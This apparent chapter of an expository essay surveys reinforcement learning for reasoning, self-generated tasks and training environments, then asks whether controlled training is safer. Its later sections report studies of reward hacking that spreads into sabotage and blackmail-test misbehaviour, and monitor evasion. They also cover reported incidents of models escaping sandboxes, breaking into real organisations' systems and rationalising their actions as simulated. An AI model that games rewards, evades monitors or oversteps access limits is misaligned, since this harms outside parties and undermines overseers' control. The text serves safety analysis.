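The Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known example, DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025. Its first version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each round of training had these steps:

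1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program extracts the final answers and compares them with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs tests instead.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the rest of its group.
4. It adjusts the network so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

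The comparison in step 3 gives each attempt a score called its advantage. If r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt i, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, no attempt is better than any other, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

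DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, but it did not grade the reasoning. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that this left the model free to find its own route to the answer. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model wrote longer answers, checked its steps and tried alternative methods, although this stage of training included no examples of this. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 on thousands of worked examples before starting reinforcement learning.

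### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's checking and backtracking looked like new abilities, but researchers soon found both in models that had only been through pretraining. This started a dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. To investigate, researchers give the base model, the one from before reinforcement learning, many attempts at each problem. If it has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

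$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 60 per cent chance of solving each of 70 per cent of the problems and no chance of solving the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Problems the base model solves | Problems the trained model solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 42% |
| 4 | 8% | 68% |
| 16 | 28% | 70% |
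| 64 | 73% | 70% |
| 256 | 99% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer. But it can no longer solve almost a third of the problems, and the base model overtakes it at about 60 attempts.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* On tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models matched or overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Distillation, in which a model learns from a fixed dataset of a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

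Lucky guesses can inflate the base model's results. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses per problem would get about 23 per cent of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions to the hardest problems by hand and found that most used valid reasoning, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The stronger reply is that the trained models had practised too briefly on too few kinds of problem. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. Training helped most with the kinds of problem the starting model was worst at. In mathematics, where the starting model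 was already strong, training sometimes failed to widen the range of problems it could solve, and sometimes narrowed it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary training has trouble extending the range of problems a model can solve. The problems that most need new kinds of reasoning are the ones the model always fails, so they provide no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts per visit, it will need about 6,250 visits on average to see one success. A curriculum that starts with easier problems can raise the success rate on harder ones until they begin to provide a signal.

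Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy of this kind in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They made families of programming puzzles that their starting model never solved in many attempts. They first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model's accuracy stayed near zero for a long period, then rose abruptly to nearly perfect. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability, at least in a narrow domain. The model could recombine its new skills but still did poorly on puzzles that needed a fundamentally different approach.

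By late 2026, researchers were also looking at which words in an answer account for the improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

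The researchers then made a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer, except that wherever the two models disagreed about the likeliest next token, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4 per cent of tokens, yet the hybrid's accuracy with one attempt was 18.4 per cent, which recovered nine-tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 per cent of the gain. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy fell to 4.5 per cent. Evidently the useful skill was pausing at the right moments, which a fixed rule could not reproduce.

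With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, significantly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that reinforcement learning had taught the model some good decisions but also made its answers less varied, which hid part of the benefit when it had many attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that training made new lines of reasoning possible. Their models were also small, and had practised on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

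On long tasks, there is little difference between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 90 per cent of the time will complete the proof about once in 10<sup>46</sup> attempts. If training raises the figure to 99.9 per cent, the model will succeed 37 per cent of the time. The first model was already able to make each decision correctly, but in practice it would never finish the proof. Since general intelligence means performing well on many tasks, such a large increase in reliability is a real increase in intelligence.

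The dispute still matters for how broad a system's abilities can be. If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what pretraining has already made possible, that breadth depends on the data people collected for the system. If practice can create new abilities, as *ProRL* and the programming puzzles suggest, the choice of tasks matters more, and someone has to keep finding suitable ones.

### Tasks that a model writes for itself

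In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025), a single language model wrote its own problems and solved them. Each problem involved a short program, its input and its output. The model had to predict the output, find an input that produced a given output, or write a program that fitted several examples of inputs and outputs. A computer ran the code to check that the problem was valid and to mark the answer.

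The problem-setter earned nothing if the solver always succeeded or always failed. Otherwise its reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, so a problem the solver got right a quarter of the time earned 0.75. This produces an automatic curriculum much like the regret-based maze designer's, but it doesn't need a second agent to estimate the best possible score.

This training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent, although it had practised only on programs. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems chosen by people. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

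The transfer from code to mathematics is impressive, but "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. The starting model had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing and code, and some of the gain in mathematics probably came from drawing out what it had already learned. Learning to set better problems was also not very important. In a control experiment, the researchers trained only the solver while an untrained problem-setter still wrote the problems, and the overall score fell by just 1.4 points.

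Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and evolving problems more directly in *DÉJÀQ*. They began with human-made templates for school-level word problems. A language model then rewrote the problems by changing the story's setting, adding irrelevant details or changing the mathematics. The system kept a collection sorted by setting, and a new problem replaced an old one in its category if it was more learnable. They defined learnability as p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. It peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to about 0.02 when it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

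The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training.

| Training | Template problems | Template problems with two extra clauses | MATH-500, a broader mathematics test | Creative problems written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 88.0% | 62.6% | 68.0% | 86.6% |
| Random template problems | 85.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| The most learnable template problems | 87.6% | 46.4% | 63.2% | 79.6% |
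| Rewritten problems (DéjàQ) | 94.1% | 65.5% | 69.6% | 89.0% |

The evolving problems gave better results than the templates on every test, but much of the difference came from the model getting worse after practising on the templates. DéjàQ's gains over the starting model on the two least familiar tests, 1.6 and 2.4 points, were within the margin of error. The experiment shows that narrow practice can damage a capable model and that variety can prevent this, but it gives only weak evidence that the model became more general.

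Many of the new problems were also faulty. When the starting model made all three kinds of change, 44 per cent of its problems were invalid, for instance because the recorded answer was wrong. With the trained model, 37 per cent were invalid, and the problems that looked most learnable were now the most likely to be invalid. A problem with a wrong recorded answer can look learnable if the solver sometimes makes the same mistake. Röpke and colleagues suspect that writing new and correct problems gets harder as the solver improves, and they recommend training the problem-writer as well. They also kept adding some of the original templates to stop errors from building up, so the search still depended on human work.

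*Absolute Zero* avoided this difficulty because running a program always gives its true output. It could therefore keep generating valid problems, but only about programs.

### Adding environments

Developers can broaden training by adding environments as well as problems. Luo and colleagues distinguish an environment's rules from the task designers set in it. The same maze, for example, can be used for finding an exit, patrolling corridors or avoiding traps. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that adding tasks within one environment cannot replace adding environments, because an agent trained under only one set of rules has never had to adapt to another. Researchers use quite varied environments for language-model agents. The five in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) are an online shop, a question-answering task with search results, a simulated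 household, a grid world and a crafting game.

*Agent-World* (2026) measured how test scores changed as the number of training environments grew from 0 to 1,978. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent. The score on a web search test rose from 7.0 to 47.0 per cent, and the score on a database test rose from 4.8 to 19.9 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments, and scores rose more slowly after that.

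*EnvFactory* (2026) found the same flattening on a much smaller scale. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, perhaps because the later ones overlapped with those already included. Its model trained on only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks but outperformed others trained on far more environments and tasks, so the number of environments is a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from them.

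Curves like these are less conclusive than the CoinRun results, because extra environments usually bring extra tasks. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) comes closer to separating the two effects. It compared a model trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with one trained on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments, whose tasks included predicting a program's output and inferring a program from examples. The second model did better on mathematics tests outside its training, despite training on fewer problems. Variety is a likely reason, although the two sets also differed in where the problems came from.

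*EnvHarness* (2026) compared ways of choosing practice environments while keeping their number equal. Its agent wrote down skills as it practised and looked them up when repairing software, while its weights stayed fixed. The success rate was 52.1 per cent with skills from ordinary benchmark environments and 50.4 per cent with skills from automatically generated ones. Skills from environments altered to target the agent's weaknesses gave a higher rate than either. This agrees with the results from POET and PAIRED that learners gain more from worlds at the edge of their ability than from additional worlds chosen without regard to the learner.

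Agents can learn some skills by training in a single world. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for facts about a fictional world. The agents then did about as well in a newly invented world with different facts, and in another world ten times as large. They could not have memorised the answers, so they must have learned how to search. But the questions were similar in every world, so the result doesn't conflict with the argument that an agent must train under several sets of rules to learn how to adapt to new ones.

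Varied environments do not always help. Training on the automatically generated environments in *EnvScaler* (2026) improved results overall, but small models often learned poor strategies from reinforcement learning and struggled in unfamiliar environments. The paper attributes this to their weaker starting abilities and errors in the rewards. An agent apparently needs considerable general knowledge before it can benefit from varied environments, which fits the finding that SIMA 2 generalised much better than a predecessor without a language model.

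### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, built a test that depends less on familiar tools and facts. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of the test, describes small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules, the goal and a way to reach it. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. To keep the games varied, the designers considered two of them probably too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions.

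According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 that the foundation withholds for official tests and competitions. A player earns full credit for a level by completing it in as few actions as people need on their first try. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets about a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets about 1 per cent.

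In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's list of results shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8 per cent in early July, Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent later that month, GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in September and GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. The model described each game's workings as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Richens and colleagues' theorems broadly predict this, since an agent that reliably achieves varied goals must have learned how its world works.

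These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. A provider's own adapter can also preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long histories. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) shows that such changes let GPT-5.6 finish all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on the standard harness from December.

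| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The gap is a reason not to compare scores from different harnesses, but the higher scores are still real. People also remember what they have tried, and the adapters don't supply a game's rules or tell the model how to explore.

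An agent must explore during the test here, but it doesn't need further training to do so. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a freely available language model that scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard. It tried a few actions at a time, recorded which rules it had confirmed or ruled out, and saved useful scripts in its own files. It did not train any weights on the test games or use a separately learned exploration method.

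Such results don't show what the earlier training must contain. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in the spring that models reasoned well only where they had enough background knowledge and their training had offered an exact check of success. The foundation suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles similar to those in its two previous tests. As evidence, it noted that a Gemini model had used those tests' numerical colour code, which the prompt never mentioned. Developers could likewise generate thousands of games resembling the public ones. The September scores show that unfamiliar games didn't remain beyond such models for long, but they can't show how much of the skill came from practice on similar games.

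These games also aren't very open. Most people can finish one within minutes, nothing changes until the player acts, and each level has a fixed end condition. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can create new ideas rather than apply known ones.

### Who builds and scores the environments

Language-model agents now train in far more varied worlds than AlphaZero did, and programs create many of them. A language model that writes the code for new environments is not clearly a static simulator in Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette's sense, because nobody has listed everything it might write. Systems such as *EnvHarness*, which looks for an agent's weaknesses and alters environments to target them, also have a simple version of the outer loop that Jiang and colleagues consider essential to open-ended training.

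Designers still decide what counts as success. The problem-setter in *Absolute Zero* can invent any task, as long as the task concerns a program and running the code can check the answer. DéjàQ can change a word problem in many ways, but it rewards only a match with the recorded answer. *EnvScaler* checks whether the agent has left a simulated system in the right state. Such rewards leave out the many tasks that people care about but cannot check automatically.

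For now, people and companies do most of the searching for new kinds of task. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that assembling knowledge and building checks is expensive, and predicts that developers will start with the fields that promise a return. Jiang and colleagues count a designer's choice of data as exploration, so by their broad standard this search is open-ended, though the model does only part of it. The search also leaves gaps where checking is difficult. In Patel's discussion, John Schulman says that research and engineering are still held up where models have worse judgement than people or cannot check their own work well enough.

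## Whether open training is less safe and controlled training safer

If the argument for tight control is right, a system whose designers chose its data, tasks and reward should be safer than one that found its own. The evidence comes from small game-playing agents, from language models that researchers deliberately allowed to cheat, and from real break-ins that AI models committed during security tests in 2026. It is mixed, partly because controls on data, rewards, tasks and actions affect safety differently.

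### A wrong goal from too little variety

In the standard version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that simply runs right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this version and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

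In goal misgeneralization, a learner keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues think it may be more dangerous than ordinary failure, because an incompetent agent only causes accidents, while a competent one can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it fairly often, since the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.1 per cent of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that this small advantage may come only from avoiding hazards.

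Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the error, and doing it more often reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins evenly over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Agents in a maze game needed more variety. Those that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there when it was elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

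More variety gave these agents a better goal, which is evidence against the idea that narrower training is safer. But the variety had to be in the one feature that happened to coincide with the reward, since training on 100,000 varied levels had left the problem in place. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an agent needs fairly diverse training to misgeneralize in this way, because one that has only memorised a few levels will fail on new ones. Variety in other features can therefore make an agent more capable without correcting its goal.

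The CoinRun researchers knew which feature to vary, but designers of a general system could not list every feature that might coincide with its reward. An automatic curriculum might find some of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using simple grid worlds in which only a few levels distinguished the intended goal from an easier substitute. Agents trained on levels chosen for high regret were less likely to learn the wrong goal than those trained on randomly chosen levels, though the method did not always work. It can only help if the level generator can produce levels that distinguish the two goals, so no curriculum could correct the CoinRun agent if the generator always put the coin on the right.

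Training data cannot resolve some ambiguities. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its designers may have wanted it to seek lines or yellow objects, but the reward in training had never distinguished the two.

### Cheating that spreads

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the CoinRun agent as a famous case of a model doing the right thing for the wrong reason. A language model could similarly learn to pursue high marks instead of good work. In training, good work is usually what earns high marks, but when a task has a loophole, a model can earn them without doing the work well.

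MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what happens next in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by trial and error in programming environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating, taken from Anthropic's real training runs. One cheat made a program exit early with a signal that the tests had passed.

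As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour in other settings also got worse. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals, although it had never been rewarded for either. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The detectors it produced were on average 65 per cent as effective as those from an ordinary model.

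Standard safety training, which used chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better:

- preventing the cheating itself, for instance by closing the loopholes
- making the safety training more varied
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called inoculation prompting

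With inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, it still cheated in over 99 per cent of attempts, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This is probably because a model that cheats against its instructions learns to break rules in general, while one that cheats with permission learns only to exploit tests.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, a freely available model. They deliberately made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that cheating was the way to pass. Within 24 training steps, the models that discovered the cheats were using them in nearly every attempt. Their average misalignment score rose as they cheated more. That score included tests of whether a model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that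 never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

Closing the loopholes worked again, and so did inoculation prompting. But Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model may pass the usual tests but still misbehave in this way when it meets particular triggers.

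Jose and Stastny also tried to solve the problem by controlling the data, but their results show that designers can choose exactly what a model reads and still be wrong about what it will learn. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model seemed to accept this, speaking favourably of reward hacking and maintaining its view in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. On a scale where higher is worse, its scores in four training runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were meant to break.

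These results support part of the case for control, because trial and error led to a strategy that nobody wanted and its effects spread well beyond the original task. But the environments were not open, since designers had fixed every task and reward, and the harm came from flaws in those rewards. Checking the environments better, which is a form of control, did help. Narrowing the range of tasks would not have closed any of the loopholes.

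### Penalties for rule-breaking

Developers could also train a monitor to spot cheating and subtract a penalty whenever it does. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why this can fail. Suppose breaking a rule increases the expected reward for a task by G, the monitor detects the violation with probability q, and the penalty is F. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever

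$$G > qF$$

If G is 1 and F is 10, a monitor that detects 20 per cent of violations imposes an average penalty of 2, so the model earns more by obeying the rule. If the model learns to disguise its violations and the monitor detects only 5 per cent, the average penalty falls to 0.5 and the model earns more by breaking the rule. More training can therefore make a model less safe, even though the rule and the penalty stay the same.

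Baum adds that a model that can recognise safety training may learn to obey the rules only during that training. Baum infers this from incentives rather than measuring it, but it fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks after safety training on conversations.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tested a way to avoid the problem. When a monitor detects a cheat, their method directs what the model learns from it into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. Deleting these parameters can remove cheats the monitor missed as well as those it caught, while the model still learns the intended task. So far they have tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

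### Models that set their own tasks

*Absolute Zero*, in which a model wrote its own programming problems, offers a small piece of evidence about more open training. Zhao and colleagues reported that the version based on Llama-3.1-8B sometimes produced worrying reasoning. In one case, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and said such systems still need oversight.

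The example is weak evidence, although it is alarming to read. It shows the model writing text, not taking a harmful action. The training rewarded correct answers about programs and did not score what the reasoning said about people, so strange remarks could appear without being rewarded. Zhao and colleagues also didn't report how often the same starting model would make such remarks after training on problems chosen by people.

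A broader study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025), found that several models became less safe after improving themselves with data or tasks they had generated. It also found that one agent became less likely to refuse requests for malicious code after it built up a memory of its past work, with no change to its weights, so an agent can evidently become less safe even after its designers finish training it.

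Self-generated tasks may not have caused these results. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training on ordinary, harmless data chosen by people could also weaken a chat model's safeguards. To isolate the effect of openness, researchers would have to give two copies of a model the same amount of further training, one on tasks it generates itself and the other on tasks from people.

### When a boundary fails

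Control over a system's actions matters most when control over its aims has failed. In 2026, several companies found that their control over actions had failed too. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, after searching its own records, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

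In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. All four occurred in security exercises built by an outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Some runs lasted more than 30 hours. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

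The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. When researchers replayed the episode, the model kept engaging with the target in about 69 per cent of attempts. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23 per cent, and an explicit message from the operator cut it to zero. Clear limits would probably have prevented much of the harm in that case, but the original instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

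Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Stronger evidence had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A monitor reviewing the transcript afterwards flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

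Anthropic could not find a single root cause. One possible cause it suggested is that developers train models mostly in simulations, so a model that is uncertain where it is may tend to conclude that it is in one. In about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions on the grounds that a website or application was fake. It was right that they were fake, but a model that learns in a sandbox that drastic actions have no real consequences may be more dangerous outside it.

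Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in a security exercise, and the percentage in which it tried to get past a sandbox boundary during other technical work.

| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
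| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Safety did not improve steadily with newer models in these tests. The newest two did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but they took harmful actions in the security exercise at least as often as Opus 4.6 had. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the tests were simulated.

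A model can also look safer because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better in follow-up tests because of improved training or because they detected the evaluation. If the second explanation is right, the improvement may not carry over to real use.

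### What more varied safety training did

A comparison Anthropic made while developing Mythos 5 helps separate the effects of different kinds of training. The company trained one version with a few environments designed to teach respect for boundaries and another without them. In such an environment, a task might be impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model would earn reward only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The version trained without these environments scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the environments out.

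A later experiment started from a checkpoint midway through the model's reinforcement learning. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more severely biased reasoning. Further training with a broader set of these environments lowered the average to 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. The experiment used only 12 test scenarios and one alternative version of the model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

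The result resembles those from CoinRun and from MacDiarmid and colleagues. In all three, greater variety improved behaviour when the added situations distinguished what designers wanted from unintended behaviour that training would otherwise have rewarded. People chose those situations for that purpose, so the results support diverse training under close supervision more than they support a narrow curriculum or an unsupervised search.

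Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in environments that encouraged reward hacking. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, this model attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight ordinary models in the table did so. Flawed training environments are therefore a plausible cause of the real incidents, although the experiment can't show how much they contributed. Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, so checks that worked for one generation may not be enough for the next.

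### Removing dangerous knowledge

Controlling the training data can limit the harm a system is able to do, even if its aims are bad. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training computation. The models knew much less about the dangerous topics than unfiltered models did, but performed about as well on unrelated tests.

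It was also hard to teach the filtered models what they had missed, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. Safeguards added after training broke down more than ten times as quickly. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain those models however they like.

Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data did not stop the model from using that information when someone put it in the input. An agent with a search tool could therefore find what its training had left out. A system that kept gathering its own training data would have to continually filter everything it collected. A fixed dataset is much easier to control, which is one practical advantage it has over open-ended exploration.

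Hacking is harder to filter out than biology. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. Its predecessor had scored only 33 per cent. Filtering probably had a limited effect because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Making a biological weapon depends more on specialised facts, which a filter can remove with little effect on other abilities.

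Deleting knowledge also takes it away from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers or security engineers. In July 2026, Anthropic described a possible compromise in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The method confines knowledge that has both good and harmful uses to separate modules within a language model, which developers can switch on or off. It would suit a company that keeps the model on its own computers better than one that publishes the weights, since anyone with all the modules could switch them on.

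### Safety from control and safety from weakness

A system can be safe because its developers have trained and contained it well, or because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relied on both reasons. It argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophic harm. From these and other claims, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

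METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, agreed with the rating but gave less credit to control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

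METR described its review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, the review seriously weakens any argument that tightly controlled training must be working because no catastrophe has happened. If models are safe now mostly because their capabilities are limited, that protection will shrink as they improve.

Safety is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled way to tell whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a safety benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass the benchmark. Cotra also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the 2026 incidents, so tighter control has already slowed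 training.

None of these studies compares two equally capable systems, one that kept finding its own tasks and one that trained on a fixed set. Equal capability matters because a weak system can look safe while having worse aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrowly trained agent attempts something harmful in 20 per cent of runs and succeeds in a tenth of them, while an openly trained agent attempts it in 10 per cent and succeeds in half. The narrow agent then causes harm in 2 per cent of runs and the open one in 5 per cent, although the narrow agent tries twice as often. Counting incidents would make narrow training look safer, but that advantage would disappear once the narrow agent became as skilled as the open one.

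## Open-ended search inside fixed limits

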